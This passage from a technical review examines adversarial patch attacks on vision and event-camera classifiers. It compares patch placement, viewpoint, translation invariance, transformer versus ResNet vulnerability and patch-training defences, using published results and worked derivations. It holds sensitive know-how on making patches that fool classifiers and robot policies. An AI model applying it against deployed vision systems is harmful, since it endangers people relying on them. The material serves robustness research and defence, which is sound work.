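A random patch under the object reduced FastWAM's success rate to 62.25%, a larger drop than the optimised patch caused anywhere else on the table. The random patch can't have hidden the object, which lay on top of it. The paper gives no results for random patches at the other three places. Since the optimised patch was not optimised for those places, it is unclear how much of the difference in its effect comes from being near the object and how much from being where it was optimised.

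The patch kept working when the researchers moved it under a second object. In six tasks that required moving two objects, the robots completed only 10 of 300 trials with one version of the patch and 7 of 300 with the other. In 87% and 90% of the failures, respectively, they had already dealt successfully with the first object, so the patch mainly disrupted work on the object above it. An attacker could therefore choose which object to protect from the robot by moving the same patch. However, the comparison did not include a random patch, and all six tasks came from the group used to optimise the patch.

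Some comparisons of placement don't make clear whether the patch's content stayed the same. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used a generator network to create 32 × 32 patches aimed at a chosen class, and placed them in the centre, at random, or at the peak of a Grad-CAM map. The success rates for these placements were 5%, 5% and 98% on ResNet-50, and 98%, 22% and 33% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

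Kazoom and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new generator for each placement. If they did, these are results for re-optimised patches; otherwise, some are closer to results for moved patches. Two vision transformers also have the same pair of figures for random placement, which suggests a copying error. The results are too uncertain to rank the three placements.

### Changes in viewpoint

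When a patch moves across a real camera's picture, its apparent size or shape usually changes too. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) studied these changes in three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes. They optimised a patch for one view, attached it to an object in the reconstruction, and rendered the scene from other angles and distances. They also shifted the image horizontally and vertically, which moves the patch and the object together.

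In 59 scenes, each centred on a single object, targeted attacks on image classifiers became less successful as the image shifted away from the original view. The patch stayed in the same place on the object, so a change in their relative position can't explain the drop. The classifiers may have depended on position in the frame, but large shifts can also push part of the patch or object out of view.

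For untargeted attacks, Yuan and Zhang rendered the same views without the patch and subtracted the classifier's errors on them. If a classifier fails on 30% of shifted clean images and 50% of shifted patched ones, the patch accounts for only 20 percentage points. This control tests the shift both with and without the patch, but it doesn't separate the effect of the patch's content from the effect of covering part of the object.

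The researchers also checked their method against photographs of printed patches in seven real scenes, with about 300 photographs per scene. When the camera was less than a metre away and at least 45 degrees to the side, the patches succeeded only 0.19% of the time. A common shortcut, which transforms a flat picture of the patch and pastes it over the scene, predicted 59.85%, while the three-dimensional reconstruction predicted 0%. At three metres or more, however, the reconstruction overestimated the patches' success. For nearly frontal views at that distance, it predicted 42.17%, compared with a measured rate of 24.70%.

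## Shift-invariant architectures under attack

Translation invariance doesn't directly limit how an adversarial patch can change a classifier's answer. It can still affect the attack, because a classifier that can't use position has to rely on other evidence.

In the gesture classifier with three positions, a patch's position alone decided which score it raised. Suppose the classifier instead measures two kinds of motion, clapping and circling, and averages each over the three positions. A clap produces 1 unit of clapping motion in one position, so clapping averages 1/3 and circling averages 0. An attacker adds a patch that produces 2 units of circling motion. Circling now averages 2/3, so the classifier outputs "circle" with the patch in any of the three positions. If the classifier multiplies the averages by 9, the scores are 3 for "clap" and 6 for "circle", and its confidence in the wrong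 answer is 95%, the same as in the position-dependent version.

A patch that produces 2 units of shapeless motion, such as random flicker, fails against this classifier. If the flicker registers equally as clapping and as circling, both averages rise by 2/3 and the gap stays at 1/3, so the confidences don't change. In the position-dependent version, the same flicker on the right was enough to produce "right wave", because the kind of motion didn't matter. Pooling lets the attacker put the patch anywhere, but the patch must now produce the right kind of motion.

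The example assumes that the features contain no information about position, which is often untrue of real networks. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), networks can encode position in which channels are active, and averaging each channel over the image does not remove this information.

### Attacks that only shift the image

Several papers report that invariant networks are more robust to attack, but the attackers in these papers can only move the image. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) describes the simplest such attack, in which the attacker keeps moving the image until the prediction changes. The attacker does not need access to the network's weights.

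Michaeli and Soudry tested their vision transformers against an attack that uses circular shifts. They counted an image as correctly classified only if the network was right at every shift on a grid.

| Version of XCiT-Nano | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy at the worst whole-pixel shift | Accuracy at the worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 68.4% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
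| Alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

An attacker who could only shift the image lowered the standard network's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points and the alias-free network's by about 1 point. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) similarly reports that making transformers shift-invariant raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average against an attacker who picks the worst of 30 shifts.

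*Alias-Free Convnets* describes its network's robustness as "certified" because it holds for larger sets of shifts and for attackers with full access to the network. The certificate covers only translations. Certified robustness against patches would require a proof that no patch within a stated size limit can change the prediction, and a proof about shifted images does not establish that.

In *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026), Michaeli, Maron and Soudry found that giving an invariant network position information can weaken it against shifts. They trained two versions of the alias-free XCiT-Nano with position encodings, which tell the network where each tile lies. One version kept the encodings permanently. They faded the encodings out of the other over the first 320 rounds of training and trained it for 80 more without them, so it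 ended up as invariant as the original.

| Position encodings in the alias-free network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after random circular shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Kept permanently | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Used only during training | 71.1% | 71.1% |

Each figure is an average over only two training runs. When an attacker chose the worst circular shift, the network that kept its encodings lost substantially more accuracy than the other two. The gap was much smaller for shifts made by cropping or interpolation. These shifts resemble real camera movement more closely but don't exactly match the symmetry built into the network.

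Michaeli and colleagues found a more extreme case with rotations. One classifier of three-dimensional shapes, which received information about each object's orientation, was 88.0% accurate on upright objects but only 14.8% accurate when the researchers added a rotation that this information didn't cover. A rotation-equivariant version scored about 84% in both tests. Neither this experiment nor Kayhan and van Gemert's with coloured blocks included a patch, but in both, the classifier that relied on the arrangement of the training data was more accurate only when the test data kept that arrangement.

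### How invariance can shrink the margin

Invariance can also make a classifier easier to fool with added content. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) proves this for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of pixel values with a threshold.

Write x for an image with d pixels, w for the weights and w·x for the sum of products. Suppose that the classifier must put every circular shift of an image in the same class. Over all d shifts, each pixel value meets each weight exactly once, so the average of w·x is

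(1/d) (Σ w_i) (Σ x_i).

If all the shifts of an image lie on one side of a linear classifier's threshold, so does their average, which depends only on the sum of the image's pixels. A shift-invariant linear classifier can therefore separate two classes only if they differ in mean brightness, and the best such classifier gives every pixel the same weight.

The paper's main example has two training images on a grey background, one with a white dot and the other with a black dot in the same place. Grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1. The margin is the gap between the two classes' scores when the weight vector has length 1. Without the invariance requirement, the classifier can put all its weight on the dot's pixel. The two images then score 1 and −1, a margin of 2. With invariance, every weight has to be 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, so the images score 1/√d and −1/√d, and the margin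 falls to 2/√d. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 0.071.

The boundary lies halfway between the two classes. To fool the first classifier, an attacker needs a perturbation with an l2 size of 1, which erases the dot and leaves a plain grey image. To reach the boundary of the second, the attacker only has to darken every pixel by 1/784. This perturbation has an l2 size of 0.036, and the picture still looks like a white dot.

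Singla and colleagues extend the proof from linear classifiers to a simple kind of two-layer network with infinitely many units. When they trained ordinary finite networks on the two dots, fooling a fully connected network (one with a separate weight for every pixel) took a perturbation of about 1, while fooling an invariant convolutional network took only about 1/√d.

Most of this loss comes from classifying by mean brightness, which invariance doesn't require of a nonlinear classifier. For example, a classifier could add the values of the brightest and darkest pixels, which gives 1 for a white dot anywhere and −1 for a black dot anywhere. The smallest perturbation that brings the total for a white dot to 0 dims the dot to 1/2 and darkens another pixel to −1/2. Its l2 size is 0.71, whatever the size of the image. No invariant classifier can do better on both classes, because a white dot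 in one place and a black dot in another are only √2 apart. In this example, invariance alone reduces the necessary perturbation from 1 to 0.71, and reliance on mean brightness accounts for the rest of the fall to 0.036.

### The two dots with a patch

Singla and colleagues don't discuss patches. What follows is a derivation from their example and not one of their results.

Suppose an attacker can set the pixels inside a patch to any value between −1 and 1. The position-dependent classifier uses only the dot's pixel, so a patch changes its answer for the white-dot image only by covering the dot. The linear invariant classifier uses the sum of all the pixels, which is 1 for a white dot. Turning two other pixels black lowers the sum to −1 and changes the answer. A black 5-by-5-pixel patch fits in the image in 576 positions. It fools the invariant classifier in all of them, but fools the position-dependent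 one only in the 25 that cover the dot (fewer if the dot is near an edge).

Making an invariant classifier nonlinear doesn't fully solve the problem. An image with one white dot and one black dot could be the white-dot image with a black pixel added by an attacker, or a shifted copy of the black-dot image with a white pixel added. An invariant classifier has to classify both cases the same way, because only position distinguishes the original dot from the attacker's, and it can't use position. Whether it classifies the image as "white" or "black", one of the two attacks succeeds. This holds for every distance and direction between the dots, so across the two original images, adding a single pixel of the opposite colour changes the classification at exactly half of the positions away from the dot.

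The position dependence that makes the classifier resistant also makes it fail when the dot moves. The resistance is useless against an attacker who can choose the patch's location, because covering the dot works against either classifier. The resistance also depends on both classes occurring in the same place, so that giving weight to any other pixel does not help during training.

In the three-position gesture classifier, the classes occur in different places, so every place counts as evidence for some gesture, and a patch can succeed without touching the clap. Dependence on position therefore protects a classifier from patches in regions it has learned to ignore, but makes it vulnerable to patches in regions it treats as evidence. DVS Gesture is closer to the second case because it has left–right pairs.

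### Experiments with small perturbations

To test whether invariance weakens networks trained on real images, Singla and colleagues attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly changes the whole image in the direction that increases the classifier's error, while keeping the l2 or l-infinity size of the total change below a limit.

Their most tightly controlled experiment used a network with one convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the 28 × 28 MNIST digits it classified. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is equivalent to a fully connected one. Circular padding lets the filters slide, which makes the network more invariant without adding weights. Shift consistency was 18% without padding, 38% with 20 pixels of padding, and 98% with 28. The more invariant networks were less accurate under attack. Padding also changes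 how many positions the network averages over before classifying a digit, but the comparison avoids the differences in depth and training that complicate most others.

Tests on larger datasets compared existing designs. On ImageNet, AlexNet, which ends in a flattened head, had a shift consistency of 78%, while all the other convolutional networks tested were above 85%. AlexNet also kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and a sparse fully connected network had consistencies of 35% and 29%, compared with over 75% for the ResNets. Both were less accurate than the ResNets without an attack, but lost accuracy more slowly as the perturbations grew. Vision transformers were also more robust than ResNets, and their consistencies were lower, at 78% and 84% compared with 87% and 88%.

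These comparisons are much weaker evidence about invariance, because the networks differ in many other ways. For example, the ResNets in the transformer comparison used two training techniques, group normalisation and weight standardisation, that the transformers did not. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that such techniques can greatly change a network's vulnerability to patches. On CIFAR-10, a small patch fooled a ResNet-18 on 51.3% of images with weight standardisation alone and on 71.1% with both techniques.

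Singla and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which the invariant network was more robust. Each class contained n signals of length 2,000. In one version, the signals were random vectors at right angles to one another. In the other, they were waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table shows the average l2 size of the perturbation needed to change the network's answer, so larger numbers mean greater robustness.

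| Signals | n | Fully connected network | Invariant convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random directions | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

A shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency, so requiring invariance adds little for the network to separate. The shifted copies of a random signal point in many new directions, and the network has to separate all of them from the shifted copies of the other class. The researchers tentatively suggest that invariance reduces robustness when it brings the classes closer together. In a further test, fully connected networks were more robust when the guaranteed margin between the classes was wider. With a wide margin, the number of signals made little difference.

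By this account, the effect of invariance depends on the classes. Pooling would bring left-hand and right-hand waves closer together by removing the difference in position, but would barely change the distance between clockwise and counter-clockwise circles made with the same arm.

### The case for building in symmetry

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, argue that equivariance makes networks more robust. They added layers equivariant to quarter-turn rotations or changes in scale, and attacked the networks with small perturbations of the whole image. The results under PGD on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, were as follows.

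| Network | Accuracy, perturbation size 0.01 | Accuracy, perturbation size 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 2.49% | below 1% |
| With a scale-equivariant branch | 21.34% | 1.38% |
| With a rotation-equivariant branch | 24.72% | 3.81% |
| With both branches | 29.62% | 6.04% |

None of these networks was trained on attacked images. In another test, on CIFAR-10, a ten-layer network made entirely of rotation-equivariant layers kept 64.96% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.01, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary network with adversarial training.

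These gains are large, but they don't contradict the results of Singla and colleagues, because the ordinary network in the comparison is already translation-equivariant. The experiment measures the effect of adding other symmetries. Even for rotation, the evidence is mixed, since Singla and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kamath and others in which networks became less robust as they became more invariant to rotation.

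Equivariance also can't fully explain the gains. One variant had the same three branches as the best network but combined their outputs with learned weights instead of concatenating them. With ten layers, its accuracy under PGD fell to nearly zero at the larger perturbation sizes. The researchers also attacked images from CIFAR-10C, which adds natural corruptions such as fog and blur. At a perturbation size of 0.01, the network with both branches averaged 2.95% accuracy, compared with 7.28% for the ordinary network and 13.59% for the network with only a rotation-equivariant branch.

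The paper's theory is also compatible with high vulnerability. Wang and colleagues prove that the network's sensitivity to small changes is the same size at an image and at its rotated copies, but that size can still be large. They also note in the proof that symmetry doesn't constrain how the gradient varies when a perturbation moves the image away from its set of rotated copies, and a patch generally does that. They tested only small perturbations and small datasets, and list both as limitations.

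A network's lack of symmetry can serve as a defence. In *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Lindqvist (2022) flipped every ImageNet image from left to right before giving it to a ResNet-50. A PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255 reduced the network's accuracy from 77.26% to 0.00%, and flipping the attacked images restored it to 74.27%. The attacker had computed the perturbation for the unflipped image, and the network responded differently to the mirror image. A network exactly invariant to flips would have given the same output for both, so flipping would not have restored its accuracy.

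The attacker in this test didn't know about the defence. Against attackers who do, Lindqvist uses four versions of each image (the original, its mirror image, its negative and the mirror image of its negative) and accepts a label when two versions agree. Lindqvist reports accuracy close to normal here too, and argues that conflicting outputs for the different versions mislead the attacker's optimiser. None of the tests used patches. An attacker could optimise a patch over all four versions at once, much as Brown and colleagues averaged over rotations, and a patch can change pixels far more than a faint perturbation can.

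### Patches on transformers and convolutional networks

Direct evidence about patches comes from comparisons between vision transformers and convolutional networks. To make the comparison fair, Gu and colleagues trained ResNets with the same settings as DeiT, a family of vision transformers, and paired networks of similar size and accuracy. They then optimised a separate patch for each image, using Karmon and colleagues' method with pixel values in the normal range. Each patch exactly covered one of the transformer's 196 tiles, or 0.5% of the image.

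The table shows the share of images that became misclassified or, in the targeted row, became classified as the chosen target. It includes only images that both networks in a pair had originally classified correctly. For the last row, the researchers applied natural corruptions such as noise and blur to randomly chosen tiles.

| Change to the image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
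|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| Two patches | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| Four patches | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| One patch, targeted | 7.4% | 24.9% | 15.4% | 32.3% |
| 96 naturally corrupted tiles | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |

The transformers were more robust than the ResNets when noise or blur corrupted half of the image, but a single optimised patch caused them to misclassify images about twice as often. Tests with random or natural corruptions would therefore have ranked the networks in the wrong order for patch attacks.

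The ranking also reverses between small perturbations and patches. Transformers were more robust than ResNets when Singla and colleagues perturbed the whole image, but less robust to the patches here. The two groups used different networks, so training could explain part of the reversal. The size of the pixel changes probably doesn't explain it. When Gu and colleagues limited each pixel in the patch to a change of about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, they still fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on only 2.9%. The reversal seems to come from confining the attack to one region. The link between invariance and robustness in whole-image attacks may therefore not carry over to patches.

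Gu and colleagues blame the attention mechanism, which lets one tile influence all the others. Results from two other designs support this explanation. Mixer, which cuts images into the same kind of tiles but has no attention, and Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, were both about as resistant as a ResNet. The attack fooled Mixer on 31.36% of images. The pixel that most affected the network's wrong prediction lay inside the patch for 9.63% of patches on DeiT-small and 0.25% on ResNet-50. This difference fits the explanation, but even on DeiT-small the most sensitive pixel was usually outside the patch.

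When the researchers re-optimised a patch for every tile, DeiT-tiny was about equally vulnerable everywhere, which is surprising because a transformer receives position as an explicit input. ResNet-18 was much more vulnerable in the centre, even though it uses global average pooling. Since objects in ImageNet are usually in the centre, the researchers repeated the test on images with objects in the corners. Patches in the centre still worked best on the ResNet. The researchers suggest that central pixels can influence more of a ResNet's units than corner pixels can, which would be another way for position to matter in a pooled network.

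### Alignment with the tiles

Gu and colleagues also moved finished patches without changing them. Moving a patch 16 pixels places it exactly on the next tile, while moving it one pixel spreads it over two tiles. The table shows how often the moved patch still fooled the network.

| Move | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel along one axis | 0.06% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 2.54% |
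| 16 pixels along the same axis | 0.31% | 8.43% | 0.46% | 29.15% |
| 32 pixels along the same axis | 0.48% | 4.26% | 0.56% | 18.19% |
| 16 pixels along both axes | 0.35% | 4.97% | 0.49% | 21.23% |

Alignment clearly matters for attacks on the transformers. But on DeiT-small, the success rate of aligned patches fell from 61.5% in the original place to 8.43% one tile away, so the paper overstates their effect when it calls them "highly effective" after the move. Since an aligned move leaves the content of the attacked tile unchanged, the drop must come from the new position or surroundings. In *TAPDreamer*, the patch that failed in three corners of a robot's camera view had also lost its alignment with the tiles. The DeiT-small results suggest that it might have lost much of its effect even if it had stayed aligned, although it was made for many scenes and each DeiT-small patch was made for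 a single image.

An attacker who can't control alignment can still re-optimise the patch for random positions. When Gu and colleagues did this, ignoring tile boundaries, their patches fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images. This is lower than the 61.5% for aligned patches but far above the 0.27% for a patch moved by one pixel. DeiT-small also remained more vulnerable than the ResNet.

*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) goes further, with universal, targeted patches that work without alignment. Shao trained a small network to turn random noise into a patch, rather than adjusting the pixels directly, and pasted the patch at a new random position at every step. The success rates below are the share of correctly classified images that the attacked network assigned to the target class once the patch was added.

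| Patch size | Share of the image | ViT-B | ViT-L | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 pixels | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 × 80 pixels | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

An attacker who wants to be able to place a patch anywhere needs a larger one. An 80-pixel patch contains at least 16 complete tiles wherever it lies, while a 16-pixel patch usually contains none. Shao averages over random positions and doesn't include random patches as a control, so the table doesn't show whether some positions are safer than others.

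Swin was the most vulnerable of the three networks here, although Gu and colleagues had found it as resistant as a convolutional network. They attributed its resistance to local attention windows, which keep a single tile from dominating the rest. A patch covering many tiles may overcome this. The networks' training also differed between the two papers, and Shao required one patch to work on every image. A ranking of architectures under one kind of patch attack therefore may not hold under another.

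### The missing comparison

None of these patch experiments isolates the effect of translation invariance, because ResNets and transformers also differ in attention, how they divide the image, and how they combine information across it. No published experiment appears to test patches on networks that differ only in whether they are translation invariant.

The closest test is in the ImageNet-Patch benchmark, where Pintor and colleagues tried ten ready-made patches on 127 networks. One was an anti-aliased network from Zhang's work on shift invariance. Pintor and colleagues don't name its architecture, but its accuracy without a patch is almost the same as AlexNet's, which suggests it is an anti-aliased AlexNet. The last column of the table shows how often the target class was predicted across all patched images.

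| Network | Used to make the patches | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with a patch | Target class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Zhang's anti-aliased network | No | 56.6% | 19.1% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |

Pintor and colleagues optimised the patches on AlexNet and two other networks, and patches usually work less well on networks that the attacker didn't use. This could explain why the anti-aliased network looks more resistant than AlexNet, so the last three rows are a fairer comparison. The anti-aliased network predicted the target class about as often as GoogLeNet and Inception v3, but it lost 37.5 percentage points of accuracy, more than any of the three. The larger loss may come from its older architecture, so the table is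 not evidence that anti-aliasing either protects a network from patches or harms it.

Networks suitable for a proper test already exist. Michaeli and Soudry trained standard and alias-free versions of the same transformer, with nearly equal accuracy, and Chaman and Dokmanić did much the same with ResNet-18. An experimenter would need to optimise patches separately for each version, because patches made on one would give the other an advantage. The pooled gesture example suggests that a universal patch should keep more of its effect on the invariant version when moved, and that a random patch's position should matter less. The example gives no reason to expect either version to resist a patch re-optimised for it. Under the margin argument, either version could be more robust to such patches, depending on how close together invariance brings the classes.

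## Training with shifted inputs and shifted patches

A designer can also change the training data instead of the architecture. Shift augmentation trains the network on clean inputs at many positions, so that position stops predicting the class. Adversarial patch training trains it on patched inputs with their correct labels, so that it learns to classify them correctly despite the patch. The two methods correct different failures, although either might be called "training for robustness".

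### Two objectives

Write f(x; w) for the output of a classifier with weights w, y for the correct class, and L for the training loss, which is large when the classifier has little confidence in the correct class. Shift augmentation looks for the weights that minimise

E [ L( f(Tx; w), y ) ],

where E averages over the training examples and over random shifts T. Adversarial patch training, in the form that Rao and colleagues use, minimises

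E [ max L( f((1 − M)x + Mp; w), y ) ] + E [ L( f(x; w), y ) ],

where the maximum is over the patch's location M and content p. The first term is the loss after an attacker has done their worst to each image. The second is the ordinary loss on clean images, which keeps the classifier accurate when there is no attack.

Shift augmentation helps the classifier recognise a right-hand wave in an unfamiliar place, but its objective includes no content added by an attacker. Adversarial patch training includes such content but can leave the gesture in its usual place, so the classifier can still rely on position.

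Shift augmentation can leave the gesture classifier that measures clapping and circling motion at three positions vulnerable to patches. Suppose the classifier has a separate weight for each kind of motion at each position. If every gesture occurs equally often at every position, weights that start equal across positions receive equal updates and stay equal. The trained classifier then behaves as if it had global average pooling, and a patch with 2 units of circling motion turns a clap into "circle" at any of the three positions.

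Patch training can also fail if the classifier can rely only on position. In the version that measures only the amount of motion, a clap with a 2-unit patch on the right is (0, 1, 2), and a right wave with the same patch in the centre is (0, 2, 1). To classify both correctly, the classifier would have to favour the place with less motion, but clean inputs require it to favour the place with more, and no set of weights does both. Training on such examples can help only if the network has a feature, such as the shape of the movement, that distinguishes the patch from a real gesture.

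### Learning to ignore position

*Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018) measures how much a network's output changes when a handwritten digit moves by up to 10 pixels within a 40 × 40 frame. The measure is the distance between the outputs for the original and shifted digits, divided by the typical distance between outputs for different classes. A value of 0 means perfect invariance, and a value of 1 means that shifting the digit changes the output as much as changing its class typically does.

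Five small networks with different numbers of convolutional and pooling layers were each trained twice, once on 50,000 centred digits and once on 50,000 shifted ones (four copies each of 12,500 digits). Because the totals were equal, any benefit from augmentation could not be due merely to more data. Every network trained on shifted digits was less sensitive to position than every network trained on centred ones. A network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, did better than one with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits. In a deeper network, larger filters helped a little, but much less than augmentation.

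Kauderer-Abrams's conclusion that architecture plays a secondary role is too broad, because all the networks in that study had a fully connected layer near the end and none used global average pooling. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, found that VGG16 with global average pooling, trained without shifted images, reached 98% accuracy at positions where no object had appeared during training. ResNet-50 used the same kind of pooling, but its accuracy varied across the frame in a checkerboard pattern.

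Biscione and Bowers mainly wanted to know whether a network can learn invariance that carries over to new objects. They trained networks on small objects at one spot near the left edge of a large black canvas, then tested the same objects all over the canvas. On handwritten letters, a VGG16 trained from random weights scored about 5%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing among 26 letters. A VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet scored 84%. They suspected that this was because ImageNet training uses random crops, which show the network objects in many positions. Pretraining on simple pictures placed all over the canvas often had a similar effect.

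One of their experiments resembles the situation in DVS Gesture. They divided the canvas into nine areas and showed only two letters in each. Although the network saw letters everywhere on the canvas, it learned to recognise each letter only in its own area. In another experiment, some letters appeared everywhere and others only in one quadrant, and the network still did not fully recognise the confined letters elsewhere. A designer who shifted most gestures but left the hand waves in place to preserve a useful cue should therefore expect recognition of the waves to remain tied to their positions.

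Networks can also lose learned invariance through further training. One group of networks learned to recognise rendered 3D objects all over the canvas with at least 95% accuracy. After further training on the same objects at a single position, their average accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.56%. Fine-tuning a network trained on shifted images with unshifted gestures could likewise undo part of the benefit.

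### Shifting event recordings

Shifts suit event data better than many other augmentations. Li, Kim and colleagues point out in *Neuromorphic Data Augmentation for Training Spiking Neural Networks* that shifting a recording gives nearly the same events as recording a shifted scene. Changing the brightness of a finished recording has no such equivalent, because brightness determines which events occur. Their method shifts a recording by random horizontal and vertical distances, which they call "rolling", and combines this with other changes such as rotation, erasing small areas and mixing two recordings.

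The shift has to stay the same throughout a recording. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) draws one random crop per clip and applies it to every frame, because cropping each frame separately would add motion that wasn't in the original recording.

In *EventAug*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Li and colleagues' augmentations on DVS Gesture. Accuracy rose from 95.49% to 97.22% with a ResNet-34 and from 93.75% to 95.83% with a small spiking network. With 288 test recordings, these gains amount to five and six more correct answers. The comparison includes the whole set of augmentations, so the contribution of the shifts is unclear. The test recordings also show gestures in their usual places, so a gain on them is weak evidence that the network has stopped relying on position.

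The shifts in this literature are probably too small to remove the coarse position cue. *Event2Vec* (2025), a method for feeding individual events to a transformer, shifts DVS Gesture recordings by up to 16 of the frame's 128 pixels. In a made-up example, right-hand waves are centred on column 40 and left-hand waves on column 88. Shifts of up to 16 pixels would spread these centres over columns 24–56 and 72–104. These ranges don't overlap, so position alone would still identify the hand.

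The two hands' position ranges would overlap only if the maximum shift exceeded 24 pixels. Even at 48 pixels, half of each range would still be unique to one hand, and many arms would be partly out of the frame. The designer can remove the position cue completely only by giving every gesture the same distribution of positions, as Biscione and Bowers did by placing each object at random on the canvas regardless of its class. Smaller shifts still help reduce the fine-grained position dependence caused by the network's sampling grid.

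Fewer studies measure robustness than accuracy. Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Training Robust Spiking Neural Networks with ViewPoint Transform and SpatioTemporal Stretching*, rotated recordings in space and time together, which tilts the path of a moving object. They conclude that training on these recordings makes networks more robust to changes in location. But they tested robustness with the same kind of rotation rather than plain shifts, and none of their datasets contained gestures.

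*ShapeAug* (Bendig, Schuster and Stricker, 2024) added randomly moving circles, ellipses and rectangles to DVS Gesture recordings. The shapes produce events at their edges and hide any gesture events behind them. The table shows accuracy on four versions of the evaluation recordings. All the networks were also trained on shifted, rotated and flipped recordings.

| Additional training data | Unchanged | Shifted, rotated and flipped | Events removed | Moving shapes added |
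|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 87.5% | 58.0% | 63.6% |
| Recordings with events removed | 89.8% | 87.9% | 86.0% | 73.9% |
| Recordings with moving shapes | 91.7% | 90.5% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

The network in the first row lost only 2.3 percentage points when Bendig and colleagues shifted, rotated and flipped the recordings, but 26.2 points when they added moving shapes. It had learned to tolerate small changes of position but not added content. Missing events probably explain part of the larger drop, since the shapes cover some of the gesture. But they don't explain all of it, because the network trained on recordings with missing events handled those well and still scored only 73.9% when shapes were added.

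These shapes were random rather than optimised by an attacker, so the 87.9% in the last row does not estimate accuracy under a patch attack.

### Left and right hands

Shifting a recording of a right-hand wave moves the whole person, so the arm stays on the same side of the body and the label remains correct. Only the arm's position in the frame stops indicating which hand is waving. The network then has to rely on the arm's position relative to the body or on the mirror-image difference between left-hand and right-hand waves.

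Ignoring position can lower accuracy on data arranged like the training set, as it did in Kayhan and van Gemert's test with coloured blocks. How much accuracy would be lost on DVS Gesture is unknown, because the published gains come from small shifts that leave most of the positional cue intact. Some information survives without any spatial detail. *Event2Vec* reduced gesture recordings to a single pixel, leaving only the timing and polarity of events, and its network remained well above chance.

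Unlike shifting a recording, flipping it from left to right turns a right-hand wave into something very like a left-hand wave. The 2026 pedestrian study uses flips, which are harmless for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross the road because the answer is the same whether they walk left or right. *Event2Vec* uses flips for lip-reading but not for gestures.

Bendig and colleagues report flipping gesture recordings, which makes their 89.8% accuracy puzzling. Six of the eleven gestures form mirror-image pairs. If each recording were mirrored exactly half the time and kept its original label, a network could only guess between the two gestures in each pair. With equal numbers of each gesture, its expected accuracy would be at most 8 out of 11, or 73%. Either the researchers treated gestures differently from their other data, or the recordings contain further cues to which hand is moving.

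### Training on patched images

Rao and colleagues trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs. The patches were 8 × 8 pixels in 32 × 32 images, covering 6.25% of the area. Half the images in each training batch were clean, and the other half had patches computed for each image. One network trained on patches at a fixed position near the top left corner, one on patches at random positions, and one on patches whose positions the attack had also optimised.

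The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy covers the full test set. The other columns cover 1,000 test images and count an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly in all 33 attack attempts, each with up to 1,000 optimisation steps. All attacks were untargeted.

| Patches in training | Clean images | Attack at the fixed position | Attack at random positions | Attack at optimised positions |
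|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random content, random positions | 90.9% | 5.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 89.9% | 36.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Adversarial, random positions | 90.9% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial, optimised positions | 91.2% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 54.9% |

Training on random crops, a form of shift augmentation, did not stop these attacks. Rao and colleagues used such crops throughout, yet the network trained without patches misclassified essentially every attacked image. Training with patches of random content hardly helped either, which is another reason not to read Bendig and colleagues' result as protection against an attacker.

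Adversarial patch training barely reduced accuracy on clean images here. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so unlike clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't interfere with ordinary classification.

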